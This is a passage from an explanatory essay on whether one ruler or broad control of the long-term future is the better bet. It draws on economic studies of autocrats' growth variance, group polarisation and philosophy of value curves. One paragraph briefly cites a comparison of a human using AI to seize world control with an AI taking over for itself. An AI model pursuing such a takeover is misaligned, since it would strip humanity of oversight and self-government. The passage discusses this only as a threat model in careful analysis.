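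This is a serious problem for the idea that broad control is safe. A majority vote between two options turns a slight lean in either direction into near-certain victory for one side, rather than averaging the two. If nobody knows which way people lean, a vote by billions can be nearly as much of a gamble as a single ruler's choice. In the last example, a single vote on which of two futures to adopt for good would have a 30% chance of choosing the worse one. Dividing resources among the voters would give about half to people who favor the better future, whether the evidence was helpful or misleading.

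Larger groups can also do worse if the additional members are worse judges. Someone who is right 80% of the time does better alone than in a majority vote with two people who are right 60% of the time, because the majority is right only about 74% of the time. This is an old argument for rule by the wise. The philosopher David Estlund replies that nobody can identify the wise beyond reasonable doubt, and that the people excluded from such a system could rightly object to it.

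The jury theorem also assumes a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. Moral realists think moral questions have such answers, because they believe in moral facts independent of anyone's opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a standard a society built for itself would also work, provided it existed before the decision. People who think moral disagreements are only clashes of taste have to use the rules for combining preferences instead. Even where a correct answer exists, voters may not be trying to find it. Forethought worries about elections in which people vote to show loyalty to their social group.

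### What a majority can forbid

Division protects the small group that wants 100 only if the law lets it use its 20% as it likes. Forethought warns that under majority rule, the majority could ban activities or goods that a minority values highly but the majority doesn't especially value. In the example, a law against going beyond 50 would pass with 80% of the vote, and the other two groups would lose nothing because neither wants to go that far. The minority would still own a fifth of everything but couldn't use it for the one thing it cares about.

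If that minority happened to hold the correct view, the ban would cut the value of the future from 20% to zero, while a random ballot would still have a 20% chance of producing the best future. A majority might pass such a ban without any ill will, out of mild distaste or a wish for uniformity, and no one who voted for the ban would see the loss. The minority might be able to buy an exemption, but only if the law let it make the offer.

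A supermajority rule would have to be very strict to help here, since the ban would pass under a 64% threshold. An 85% threshold would block it, but would also block a ban on cruelty that only 80% of people supported. A society that wanted to protect unusual ideals without protecting torture would therefore have to agree beforehand on how to distinguish the two and write that distinction into its constitution.

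## Evidence on whether single rulers and small groups vary more

In theory, outcomes vary more under one controller than under many, although majority votes and shared errors can remove much of the difference. Economists have tried to check whether this holds in practice, mostly by comparing economic growth in dictatorships and democracies. They were testing a theory about mistakes, not studying the long-term future.

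### Sah's theory of fallible rulers

In 1991 the economist Raaj Sah conjectured that centralised societies should have more volatile economies than decentralised ones. His theory starts from the fact that all decision-makers are fallible. In a centralised society, a few people's mistakes and lucky guesses affect the whole economy, whereas in a decentralised one many people each decide about a small part of it, so good and bad decisions tend to offset each other.

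Suppose a country of 25 provinces must choose between two farm policies. The right one makes incomes grow by 3% a year, the wrong one makes them shrink by 1%, and whoever chooses has a 70% chance of being right. If one ruler chooses for the whole country, expected growth is 1.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. If each province chooses for itself and their errors are independent, expected growth is still 1.8%, but the standard deviation falls to about 0.4 points.

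This is the same averaging as in the coin example, applied to mistakes instead of values. Everyone in this country wants growth, while the controllers in the bet want different things, so evidence for Sah's theory supports step 5 of the argument only by analogy.

### Growth in dictatorships and democracies

Sah's article contained no data, as Econlib's *Democracy, Dictatorship, and the Variance of Growth* points out. *Democracy and the variability of economic performance* (Almeida and Ferreira, 2002) found that growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies, and also varies more over time within a single autocracy than within a single democracy. Both the fastest-growing and the slowest-growing countries are more likely to be autocracies. Econlib puts the variance for autocracies at 4.5 times that for democracies, which makes the standard deviation about twice as large. The post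 adds that the Communist bloc's official growth figures look bogus in hindsight, and that correcting them would probably widen the gap.

Besley and Kudamatsu (2007), in *Making Autocracy Work*, compared regimes instead of countries. They defined a regime as a run of years in which a country's political rules stayed the same, and studied the 313 that lasted at least five years and had growth data. Very high and very low growth were both more common among autocracies than among democracies. Autocracies also varied more in life expectancy and school enrolment, after allowing for income.

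Thirty-five autocracies were in the top fifth of all regimes for growth. Some of them might have grown quickly because of their country or their timing, so Besley and Kudamatsu ran three checks. They compared each regime's growth with its country's usual growth, compared it with the growth of regimes that started out equally poor, and discounted short-lived regimes that had merely recovered from a slump. Only 21 of the 35 passed all the checks that applied to them. Several East Asian autocracies failed the first check because their countries also grew quickly under other regimes.

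Neither study shows that rulers cause the wider spread. Established democracies are richer than autocracies and more like one another, so their growth might be steadier whoever governed them.

### What happens when a ruler dies

One way to isolate a ruler's effect is to study rulers who left power by chance. For *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Jones and Olken collected data on 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. They identified 57 who died in office from illness or accident and had enough growth data to study. The state of the economy is unlikely to cause a heart attack or a plane crash, so the timing of these deaths was close to random.

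For each death, Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after. The variance of the changes was 31% higher than normal, whereas it would have been about normal if leaders made no difference. They estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. As a check, they applied the same test to dates five or six years before the deaths and found nothing unusual.

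The effect came from the autocrats. The variance of changes in growth was 62% higher than normal around the deaths of 29 autocrats, which implies that one standard deviation of leader quality changes growth by 2.1 percentage points a year. A country that kept a ruler one standard deviation above average for twenty years would end up about 50% richer than it would have been under an average one. The variance around the deaths of 22 democratic leaders was exactly what Jones and Olken would expect if leaders made no difference.

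Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. But growth fell after some other leaders died, and the average change across all 57 deaths was almost exactly zero. That fits the idea that growth varies widely between rulers around a stable average, although it doesn't show that democracies have the same average.

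These estimates could be too low. If a dictator's successor resembles him, growth won't change much when he dies, even if both have a large effect on it. The same problem affects the result for democracies. Perhaps elected leaders have little power, or perhaps elections keep picking similar people, as they would if every winning candidate had promised what the median voter wanted. Either would narrow the range of outcomes, so which one is true makes little difference to the bet.

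### How much of the difference is noise

Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, asked the harder question of which leaders were good or bad for growth. They adapted a method for judging teachers by their pupils' test scores. They took growth during each leader's time in office, subtracted the regional average for the same years, and partially adjusted for growth under the country's other leaders. They then shrank the result towards zero, and shrank it further if the leader's time in office was short or the country's growth was erratic.

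Easterly and Pennings could not distinguish the effect on growth from zero for 602 of the 646 leaders who served at least three years and had complete data. In their simulations, judging leaders by average growth during their tenure produced errors twice as large as assuming that all leaders were equally good. Deng Xiaoping's effect was not statistically significant, partly because growth was also high under most other Chinese leaders. Eisenhower and Nixon were among the leaders with significantly negative effects.

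This contradicts Jones and Olken less than it seems to. Easterly and Pennings accept that leaders differ, and they estimate a similar amount of variation, 1.33 percentage points of growth a year for all leaders compared with Jones and Olken's 1.5. They argue that growth records don't reliably distinguish good leaders from bad ones. Someone betting on a controller whose values are unknown doesn't need to make that distinction, so the result matters more to someone who hopes to improve the odds by choosing a ruler with a good record.

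The comparison between autocracies and democracies matters more for the bet. The figures below are standard deviations, in percentage points of growth a year.

| | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Leader effects, Jones and Olken | 2.1 | none detected |
| Leader effects, Easterly and Pennings | 1.35 | 1.04 |
| Year-to-year noise, Easterly and Pennings | 5.0 | 2.6 |

In the second row, autocrats vary only about 30% more than democratic leaders, and the difference is not statistically significant. The studies also classify regimes differently. Easterly and Pennings count only established democracies as democracies, and group countries that moved in and out of democracy with the autocracies.

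By their figures, the yearly variance of growth is more than three times as high in autocracies as in democracies, but differences between leaders account for only about 4% of the gap. Nearly all of the rest is noise, the variation left after accounting for the leader, the country and the region. Much of it may come from bad harvests and poor statistics. But a ruler who reverses his policies every year would also add to the noise, because the method measures only each leader's average effect. *Democracy and Policy Stability* reports that taxes, spending and trade policy change less from year to year in democracies, and that this explains a large part of their steadier output.

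Lasting differences between rulers matter more for the long-term future than yearly swings, because good and bad years partly cancel out over a long reign. The evidence therefore supports a wider spread under autocrats, but it does not show how much wider.

### Sole rulers and ruling committees

"Autocracy" covers both one-man rule and rule by a party or an army council, so these averages may hide a large difference between one controller and a few. Jones and Olken found strong effects when autocrats died in countries without political parties, and none where parties existed. The contrast was similar between autocracies without a legislature and those with one. A few people who can say no may be enough to remove much of the spread, as the calculation for three controllers suggested. However, only nine of the deaths were in autocracies without parties, and fifteen in autocracies with them.

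Besley and Kudamatsu studied the selectorate, the insiders who can remove a ruler because the ruler needs their support to stay in power. Their theory is that a selectorate will dismiss a bad leader only if it expects to keep its own power afterwards. Economically successful autocracies had a 13% chance of changing leaders each year, compared with 7% in other autocracies and 26% in democracies.

Brazil's army behaved much as the theory predicts. In 1967 the generals overrode President Castelo Branco's wishes about his successor, at a time when his economic policies were unpopular with officers. The economy then grew rapidly. In Guinea, Sékou Touré ruled from independence in 1958 until he died in 1984, while the economy shrank. Young officers seized power within about a week of his death and then dissolved the ruling party. Besley and Kudamatsu infer that the party's leaders had depended on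 him for their positions and so could not have removed him without losing them.

If Besley and Kudamatsu are right, many of the best autocracies were not gambles on one person, because a group of insiders could dismiss the ruler and stay in power. Putting all control in one person's hands would remove that check. The evidence is suggestive at best. Besley and Kudamatsu found no link between turnover and success in health or education, and Spain did well under Franco, whom no group of insiders seriously challenged.

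### Powerful chief executives

There are many more companies than countries, and chief executives also differ in how much power they have. In 2005 Renée Adams, Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira studied large American firms. They treated a chief executive as more powerful if he had founded the firm, held several of its top titles, or was the only insider on its board. Share returns varied more at firms with more powerful chief executives.

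Here too, the direction of causation is hard to establish. Founders often run firms in risky industries, and a board might give its boss a free hand because the business is unpredictable. Even the most powerful chief executive has to deal with courts, competitors and shareholders who can sell, which probably makes the effect smaller than it would be for someone who answers to nobody.

### When groups moderate and when they polarise

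In a 2010 study, Adams and Ferreira examined a betting contest in Alaska in which individuals and groups guess the minute when the ice on a river will break up in spring. Groups made less extreme guesses than individuals, partly because they had to compromise when their members disagreed, which is the averaging that Sah's theory relies on. But people with extreme opinions were also less likely to join a group, so the raw difference exaggerates how much groups moderate their members.

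Discussions about values can go differently from bets, where everyone wants to guess correctly. In 1969 the psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni asked French secondary-school students for their opinions of Charles de Gaulle and of Americans. The students answered alone, then discussed the statements in small groups until they agreed on an answer, and finally answered alone again. Their initially favourable opinion of de Gaulle became more favourable, and their initially unfavourable opinion of Americans became more unfavourable.

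Psychologists call this group polarisation. Discussion moves a group further in the direction its members already leaned, so the group ends up more extreme than the average of its members' first opinions. Later research pointed to two main causes. Members mostly hear arguments for the side the group favours, and they want to seem at least as committed as everyone else.

David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie found the same effect among adults in Colorado. They had small groups from liberal Boulder and small groups from conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Discussion generally made the Boulder groups more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, which widened the difference between the two sets of groups. Members of each group also came to agree more with one another.

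Polarisation weakens the case that a small group is a safer bet than one person. Suppose ten colleagues take power together and the correlation between their values is 0.5. By the formula for similar controllers, the standard deviation of their average values is 74% of one person's. If discussion then moved the group 35% further from the neutral point, its values would vary as much as a single ruler's. To match a single ruler's spread, a hundred people with independent values would have to end up ten times as far from neutral after discussion. They would also be less likely to polarise, since they would have no common leaning for discussion to reinforce.

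The findings on the students and the ice bettors are compatible. Groups are likely to moderate when members' opinions fall on both sides of the middle, and to polarise when most members start on the same side. A group that seized power together would probably be more like the students, with most members starting on the same side.

### From growth to moral worth

Nearly every ruler has some use for a growing economy, whether he wants schools, palaces or tanks. Differences in growth therefore come largely from skill, corruption and luck. Rulers might differ far more in what they would do with the wealth, and growth figures don't measure that. Mozambique's growth under Machel is weak evidence of the world he would have built with unlimited resources. The moral value of outcomes under concentrated control could vary much more than growth does, or less if rich and secure rulers came to want similar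 things.

None of these rulers was secure, either. Of the 1,184 departures from office that Jones and Olken recorded, 222 were depositions and 28 were assassinations. A dictator who fears a coup has to pay his generals and keep the economy going, whatever he would prefer to do, so dictators may act more alike than they would if nobody could threaten their power.

The small samples are a particular problem for studying extremely good or bad rulers, and someone who takes the bet is hoping for an extremely good one. Jones and Olken's estimate of leaders' effects assumes that their quality is normally distributed, and so does Easterly and Pennings' test of which leaders mattered. Both measure a typical difference between leaders, and neither can detect a rare ruler who is far better or worse than the rest. If one autocrat in a hundred were like that, a sample of 29 would have only a 25% chance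 of including at least one.

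## How value depends on the share of resources a view controls

We have assumed so far that a future with a tenth of its resources in good hands is a tenth as good as the best one. We can't test this assumption with records of economic growth. If a tenth of the resources is enough for most of what matters, it is better to divide control widely. If a tenth achieves almost nothing, betting on one person can make sense even for someone who doesn't like risk.

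### Jensen's inequality

Suppose a fair coin decides whether people with good values get all of the future's resources or none, and the alternative is that they get half for certain. Their average share is the same either way, but value may not be proportional to the share.

If value is the square of the share, a coin toss for all the resources has an expected value of 0.5 × 1² + 0.5 × 0² = 0.50, and a guaranteed half is worth 0.5² = 0.25. If value is the square root of the share, the toss is still worth 0.50, but the guaranteed half is worth about 0.71. If value is proportional to the share, both are worth 0.50.

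Jensen's inequality gives the general rule. If the value curve is convex, meaning each extra unit of resources adds more value than the one before, a gamble over resources is worth at least as much as getting the average amount for certain. It is worth at most as much if the curve is concave, meaning each extra unit adds less.

The shape of the curve matters more when good values are rare. The table below gives the future's expected value in the basic model of random controllers when one person in a hundred has good values.

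| Controllers | Value is the square of the share | Value is proportional to the share | Value is the square root of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 1% | 7.7% |
| Very many | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |

A single controller scores 1% on every curve, because good values then control either all resources or none, and the curve's shape between those two points doesn't affect the score. Under broad control, the same people produce a future ten times as good as the single controller's on one curve and a hundredth as good on another.

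Gambling on control of the long-term future is more attractive if value is convex in resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, call views on which value is convex very implausible. Someone who held such a view would accept a high risk of extinction for the chance of settling space slightly faster. Large societies gain from specialisation, which lets them get more from the same resources, but Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that these gains run out at a large enough scale.

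OscarD counts the added variance against concentration, assuming a concave curve. Moorhouse agreed, with the caveat that people whose view is concave about good things will usually be more sensitive to bad ones, either because harm counts for more or because its curve flattens less. He also suggested that the amount of harm might grow with the number of actors much as the amount of good does.

The caveat can reverse the conclusion. Suppose, as in the coin example, that 10% of people would do good and 1% would do harm, and that the value of the good is the square root of its share. If harm is proportional to its share, a very large group scores 32% − 1% = 31%, and a single ruler averages 10% − 1% = 9%. Now suppose that harm is also the square root of its share, and counts ten times as much as good. The large group then scores 32% − 100% = −68%, and the single ruler averages zero. A concave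 view therefore favours broad control only if using a small share of resources for harm doesn't do most of the damage that using a large share would.

### Fussy and easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value by gambles, with extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. A future is worth 0.5 if a guarantee of it is exactly as good as an even chance of the best feasible future or extinction. They call a future "mostly-great" if it scores above 0.5 and "near-best" if it scores above 0.9. By this definition, anyone who thinks a guaranteed half of all resources is better than an even chance of all or none has a concave view. Other measures of value allow a separate aversion to risk in value itself, which *Risk-averse decision theories and the choice of controller* covers.

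They test views on a future they call common-sense utopia, where a hundred billion people are alive at any time, wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. There is no war and little suffering, and the Earth is a natural paradise. On an easygoing view, a wide range of futures like this one are close in value to the best, while on a fussy view very few are. They count a view as fussy if a mostly great future would be very unlikely (they suggest a chance below 1%) unless people tried harder than they do today to bring about the best.

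Linear views are fussy, meaning that a future can seem excellent and still achieve only a tiny fraction of the possible value. There are 20 billion galaxies within reach, so on a linear view an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and left the rest empty would achieve one 20-billionth of what is possible. But a fussy view need not be convex. On a linear view, using half of all galaxies ideally is worth exactly half as much as the best future, so a guarantee of that outcome is worth the same as a coin toss between the best future and one with no value.

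Fussiness makes large risks look better than most people would expect. If most moral views are fussy, as Moorhouse and MacAskill believe, a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction is better than many guaranteed futures that seem wonderful. They add that someone could hope for such a gamble and still think it very wrong to take it on other people's behalf.

How much good resources do might also depend greatly on how they are used. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses to be far better than almost all others, and cite people who describe rare experiences as worth years of ordinary life. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. In one survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

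In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi are more cautious about this evidence and remain agnostic. Perceived brightness and loudness grow only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there are signs that pleasure does too, which suggests that extreme pleasure is harder to produce. Most people also seem to prefer ten years as good as their best moments to a one-in-a-thousand chance of ten years of the best possible experience. That suggests the best possible experience is less than a thousand times better than the best they know, although people may fail to imagine it.

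### Views with a ceiling

On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people avoid this unappealing conclusion by putting an upper limit on value, so that extra resources add less and less value as a future approaches the limit. Whether people who accept a limit should favour broad control depends on how the limit works.

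If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, the curve is almost straight over the part that humanity can affect. Suppose value is the square root of all the good in the universe, and other civilisations have already contributed a million units. If humanity adds one unit, value rises by about 0.0005. If it adds half a unit, value rises by half as much, to within one part in a million. Someone with this view should be almost indifferent between half a unit for certain and a coin toss between one unit and nothing, even though the view is concave.

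The limit could instead apply to the difference that humanity makes. This avoids the problem, but such a view can rank one option above another that is at least as likely to reach any given total for the universe.

The verdict on broad control then depends on how the view combines good and bad things. One method applies the limit to the good and the bad separately and then adds the results. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* gives the example of a civilisation spread over all 10²² reachable stars that puts one part in 10²² of its resources, about one star's worth, to bad use. The same share of the world's $400 trillion of wealth would be four millionths of a cent. If one star's worth of good things achieves more than half of the possible good, then one star's worth of bad things does more than half of the possible harm, and the future can't be mostly great.

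A society with billions of independent controllers would almost certainly include someone who caused that much harm, unless the law stopped them. With the odds in the coin example, such a society would produce nearly all of the possible good and nearly all of the possible harm, and so score about zero, while a single ruler would average 9%. Someone with this view would have a reason to prefer concentrated control even though they think good things have sharply diminishing value.

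The other method subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit. In the coin example, a large group produces ten times as much good as harm, so it could easily get close to the limit and score nearly 100%. This is the strongest case for broad control, and Moorhouse and MacAskill consider it the one kind of view that is probably easygoing. They don't find it very plausible, because it implies that if a million galaxies of horrors were exactly balanced by good elsewhere, the future would be as bad as extinction, but adding a common-sense utopia around a single star would make it near-best. If there is a limit on good but not on harm, the view could also favour extinction, because a small chance of an extremely bad future would outweigh a large chance of a very good one.

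### Value as a product

A future could also go wrong in one respect and well in every other. Moorhouse and MacAskill model this by scoring a future from 0 to 1 on several factors and multiplying the scores, so one low score makes the total low. Possible factors include how many beings exist, what their lives contain, how people treat digital minds and who owns the resources of space. A civilisation could lose nearly all its potential value even if its inhabitants were perfectly satisfied. This might be true of one devoted to learning and friendship if pleasure is all that matters, or of one made up of machines in permanent bliss if learning and friendship matter too.

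When value is the product of several factors, moderate shortfalls on all of them remove most of it. With ten factors, a score of 0.5 on each leaves 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, of attainable value, and a score of 0.9 on each leaves 0.35. A single very low score can do as much damage. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which average 0.78 but have a product of 0.021.

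They also consider the product of five independent random factors, each between 0 and 1. Its expected value is about 0.03. A quarter of futures score above 0.034, and about one in a thousand scores above 0.48. With ten such factors, the best tenth of futures contributes about four fifths of the expected value. No score can exceed 1, so the distribution isn't fat-tailed in the strict sense, but someone choosing between regimes would still have to focus mostly on a few unlikely, very good futures.

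The model may undervalue futures. Some good things can probably replace others, and if more beauty made up for less knowledge, adding the scores would be more accurate than multiplying them. The factors may also not be independent. If each future had a single random score that applied to all ten factors, the expected value would be 1/11, or about 0.09, instead of 0.001. The average score on each factor would be unchanged, but high scores would occur together.

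This gives concentrated control a possible advantage that averages don't capture. A person with good judgement who settled all ten questions might get most of them right, whereas ten committees that each settled one would rarely all be right. But a thousand people who each settled all ten questions for their own territory would have the same advantage, so the argument supports having the same person or group make related decisions, but it doesn't show that one person or group should control everything.

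### Blending and dividing

People who disagree about what the future should contain can apply one compromise policy to all resources instead of dividing them. Suppose two equally large groups disagree about all ten factors. Whatever scores 1 for one group scores 0 for the other, and a compromise scores 0.5 for both.

If the two groups compromise on all ten factors, the future is worth about 0.001 to each. If they divide the resources, each group scores 1 on every factor within its own half, so on a linear view the future is worth 0.5 to each. Tossing a coin for all the resources also has an expected value of 0.5 for each group, so it is about 500 times as good as compromising but no better than dividing. Compromising would beat dividing only if the compromise scored at least 0.93 on all ten factors for both groups.

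Blending all views into one compromise policy for the whole cosmos can make the future almost worthless on a fussy view. This can't happen if the galaxies are divided among the views, because each view's supporters put their share to the use they think best. The argument for the bet is therefore persuasive only against blending. If one person in ten is good, a ruler picked at random has a 10% chance of producing the best future, while the blend might be worth a fraction of 1% of that future's value. Someone who expects blending has good reason to prefer the random ruler, even if they aren't risk-seeking. But on a linear view, where value is proportional to resources, the random ruler has no higher expected value than dividing the galaxies.

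On a concave view, dividing the resources is better than tossing a coin for all of them. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) argues that groups with rival values may all do better in expectation by compromising than by fighting until the winner takes everything. Trade between the holders of the shares could improve on a simple division, and Forethought thinks the most likely route to a mostly great future is partial agreement followed by trade or compromise. *Trade between controllers with different values* covers these gains.

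Dividing works less well when people care about what happens in each other's shares. On some environmentalist views, the only good outcome might be to keep most of the reachable universe as a nature reserve, so preserving only half could be a catastrophe. Someone who objects to inequality for its own sake might also object to a universe where some groups live short biological lives and others live long enhanced ones. People also can't divide every decision. A society can't both settle other stars and leave them all alone, and a weapon that could destroy everyone endangers every share.

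### Uncertainty about the curve

Someone who doesn't know which view is right can average them only by choosing a common scale, because the views don't come with one. Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much depends on this choice with two options that resemble the bet. The cautious option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia.

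They divide their confidence equally among three views: one with no limits on value, one with an upper limit but no lower one, and one with both. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best feasible future on the first view and 0.8 on the other two. The obvious method is to assume that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. Common-sense utopia is then worth about 0.53 on average, and the cautious option scores about the same. The ambitious option scores about −330 if the dystopia is the worst feasible future, because the view with no lower limit values that future at −10,000.

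If the scale instead gives every view the same variance of value across possible outcomes, the cautious option is only slightly better. Under a third method, which compares the views in pairs using the judgements each pair shares, the ambitious option is far better.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the obvious method because it depends on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe within reach was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under the obvious method, that discovery should have cut the weight of unlimited views to less than a billionth of its previous level. Moorhouse and MacAskill tentatively conclude that when every option is better than extinction, unlimited views should count for more than limited ones. If they are right, the curve that matters most is close to a straight line, and concavity is only a weak reason for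 broad control.

### Whether the middle exists

The bet assumes that broad control leads to a middling future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that likely futures may instead divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. In the precise version of this idea, which MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy, the value of possible futures clusters around two points, one near zero and one very high, and nothing people do could produce a future outside those clusters.

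If Dichotomy were true, broad control couldn't offer a safe, middling outcome. Every form of government would have some chance of each of the same two outcomes, and the best form would be the one with the highest chance of the good outcome. This supports Bostrom's Maxipok rule, which is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

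Maxipok can conflict with worries about concentrated power. Forethought imagines a world government that would reduce the chance of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, making the future 5% less valuable. Following Maxipok would mean choosing the world government, even though the future's expected value would be 95% of its full value with the government and 99% without it.

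MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons for believing Dichotomy. First, every reasonably good civilisation might drift towards the best one, but one ruled by a permanent dictator might not, since he could learn what is good and not care. Second, value might have a low upper limit that most surviving futures would come close to. But the limit would have to be low enough for most futures to come near it and high enough that the present world hasn't already done so, and futures that contained a lot of harm would still vary in value. Third, the best use of resources might be more than a thousand times better than the other likely uses, so only futures devoted to it would have much value.

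Dichotomy, the idea that the future's value is all or nothing, fits the product model well but is less plausible when resources are divided. If people who want the best use hold 30% of the galaxies, the future is worth about 30% of the best possible one, even if the other 70% is worthless. Individuals can also split their own budgets between morality and other things. The outcome would be all or nothing only if society always acted as one. Concentrated control would roughly create such a society, so dichotomy is more plausible under one-person rule than under broad control.

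### When the expected value is undefined

Every comparison so far assumes that the future has an expected value, but the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson argues in *The unexpected value of the future* that it may not. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that lives matter equally whenever they occur, that an outcome's value is the sum of the value of its lives, and that the best option is the one with the highest expected value.

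The Pasadena game is a simple example of the difficulty. A player tosses a coin until it first lands heads, which happens on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ. The player then wins 2ⁿ/n if n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n if n is even. The expected value would be the sum 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on, but adding the terms in a different order can give any total, so the game has no expected value.

Expected value is also undefined in Wilkinson's model of the distant future. Life spreads to clusters of galaxies that the expansion of the universe eventually cuts off from one another, so no single disaster can reach them all. Each cluster is at least as likely to found new ones as to die out. The value of a future is proportional to the number of years that clusters of life exist, and the average year may be good or bad. Very long futures are unlikely, but not unlikely enough to offset their size. Good futures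 therefore contribute an infinite positive amount to the expected value and bad ones an infinite negative amount, and these have no defined sum.

Even if the model is probably false, giving it any positive probability alongside other predictions leaves the whole mixture without an expected value. Expected value theory then can't rank any two options, including two breakfast cereals with identical consequences, or one ruler and a hundred.

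Uncertainty about morality can produce the same result. Forethought considers someone who thinks the best use of resources might be a thousand times better than ordinary uses. That person should also take seriously the possibility that it is a hundred thousand or ten billion times better. If confidence in these views falls more slowly than the stakes rise, the expected value grows without limit, as in the St Petersburg game, where a prize doubles each time a coin lands tails, until it lands heads. MacAskill and Assadi take this as a sign that some methods of comparing moral views give too much weight to extreme ones.

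One way to avoid Wilkinson's problem is to let very large amounts of good and harm count for progressively less, fast enough for the sum to converge. Wilkinson prefers to extend expected value theory while keeping its verdicts. His method removes equally probable slices from the best and worst ends of the distribution, averages the rest, and takes the number this average approaches as the slices shrink. A distribution that is symmetric around zero then has a value of zero, and most comparisons are possible again.

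Strangely, the extension implies that if the distant future is more likely to be good than bad, any increase in the chance of a good future, however tiny, outweighs any finite benefit to people alive now. A regime that slightly improved those odds would therefore be worth any finite amount of hardship today. The method also violates independence, the rule that mixing each of two options with the same third option should never change which is better. Wilkinson accepts that even this method might fail in more complicated models of the future.

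Regimes may still be comparable if the number of controllers doesn't affect how much value is attainable. If the same regime achieved the larger expected share at every possible size of the future, the undefined total might not matter. But a dictator might forbid settlement beyond the solar system, or a divided society might spread faster because its members raced one another. Comparing shares would then not be enough, because the number of controllers would affect the size of the future as well as the share that good values receive.

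## The good and the bad extremes of one-person rule

The coin example used invented odds, with one ruler in ten creating a perfect future and one in a hundred a horrific one. Better numbers would depend on what the best and worst rulers would do, and on how often people like that come to power.

### What a good ruler would have to do

To create one of the best futures, a ruler would have to find out which futures are best, want one of them, and devote nearly all his resources to it. Some people think ordinary goodwill would be enough. A commenter on *Alignment to Evil*, an online essay about authoritarians gaining control of superintelligent AI, argues that even a ruler with a tiny interest in other people's well-being could produce huge amounts of it, because he would only have to tell his AI to do so. If he wanted people to worship him but didn't mind how they otherwise spent their days,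 he could have everything he wanted while still letting them have most of what they wanted.

This is a good reason to expect the ruler's subjects to have pleasant lives, but a weaker reason to expect a high score. The same commenter says that a ruler who devotes some fraction of his effort to well-being achieves that fraction of the best possible outcome, so a tiny interest would achieve a tiny fraction. On a linear view, a ruler who kept ten billion people in luxury and left the other galaxies empty would score almost zero.

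A sole ruler might well spend more on himself than the usual argument suggests. As Forethought describes it, people soon run out of selfish uses for money, so someone unimaginably rich would spend nearly all of it on others even if he cared about them only a little. But some selfish wants have no natural limit. A ruler might collect galaxies for the sake of owning them, or fill them with blissful copies of himself. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. If value is linear in resources, a ruler who was equally generous and spent his gifts perfectly would achieve 6% of attainable value. Forethought treats this figure as only weak evidence, and a ruler of everything, unlike a billionaire, would have no rivals to outspend.

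### What a bad ruler might do

The most obvious danger is deliberate cruelty. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, compares a person who uses AI to take over the world with an AI that takes over for itself. He tentatively leans towards thinking the person would be worse, partly because he thinks people are more likely to act out of sadism or revenge.

Cruelty can also come from a sense of justice. *Alignment to Evil* mentions a finding that a tenth of people say they want to create a hell with eternal suffering. A commenter there suspects that many of them were joking, since about that many people will pick the most deranged answer in any survey. Jokers may explain part of the figure, but in one survey of about a thousand people, the researchers counted only those who agreed that we should create a hell if none exists, chose "forever" from eleven possible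 durations, and thought that at least 1% of people deserved it. Someone answering at random would rarely meet all three conditions, yet 10% to 14% of Americans and 16% to 19% of Chinese respondents did. Endorsing a hell in a questionnaire is very different from creating one, but an all-powerful ruler could easily create one.

Another commenter on the essay points out that people can be very kind to those they care about and sadistic towards everyone else. A ruler's average kindness would then matter less than whom he cared about, and that group would probably exclude people who opposed him.

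Suffering could also be a by-product of something the ruler wanted. Humans kill about 200 million chickens a day, many of them after miserable lives in factory farms, and hardly anyone wants the chickens to suffer. Forethought worries that selfish people might create digital servants with bad lives if they gained from doing so. A ruler curious about history might simulate it in detail, including wars and plagues, with simulated people who could feel them.

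Even a kind ruler might make a grave moral error and never correct it. For example, he might be sure that digital minds feel nothing and refuse to listen to counterarguments. *David Althaus's Shortform* suggests that malevolence and ideological fanaticism might survive even long reflection. Althaus finds it plausible that some fanatics would regard giving up their beliefs as the greatest possible evil, and would use AI to make reality fit those beliefs instead. *Whether controllers' values improve or diverge once they hold power* discusses how likely rulers are to change their minds.

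Most errors by a sole ruler wouldn't produce a horrific future. A ruler who kept the universe empty because he liked solitude, or who covered it in monuments, would waste nearly all of its potential value, but the result would be worth about zero. The bad extreme contains only futures with enormous suffering or something comparably awful.

### How bad the worst future could be

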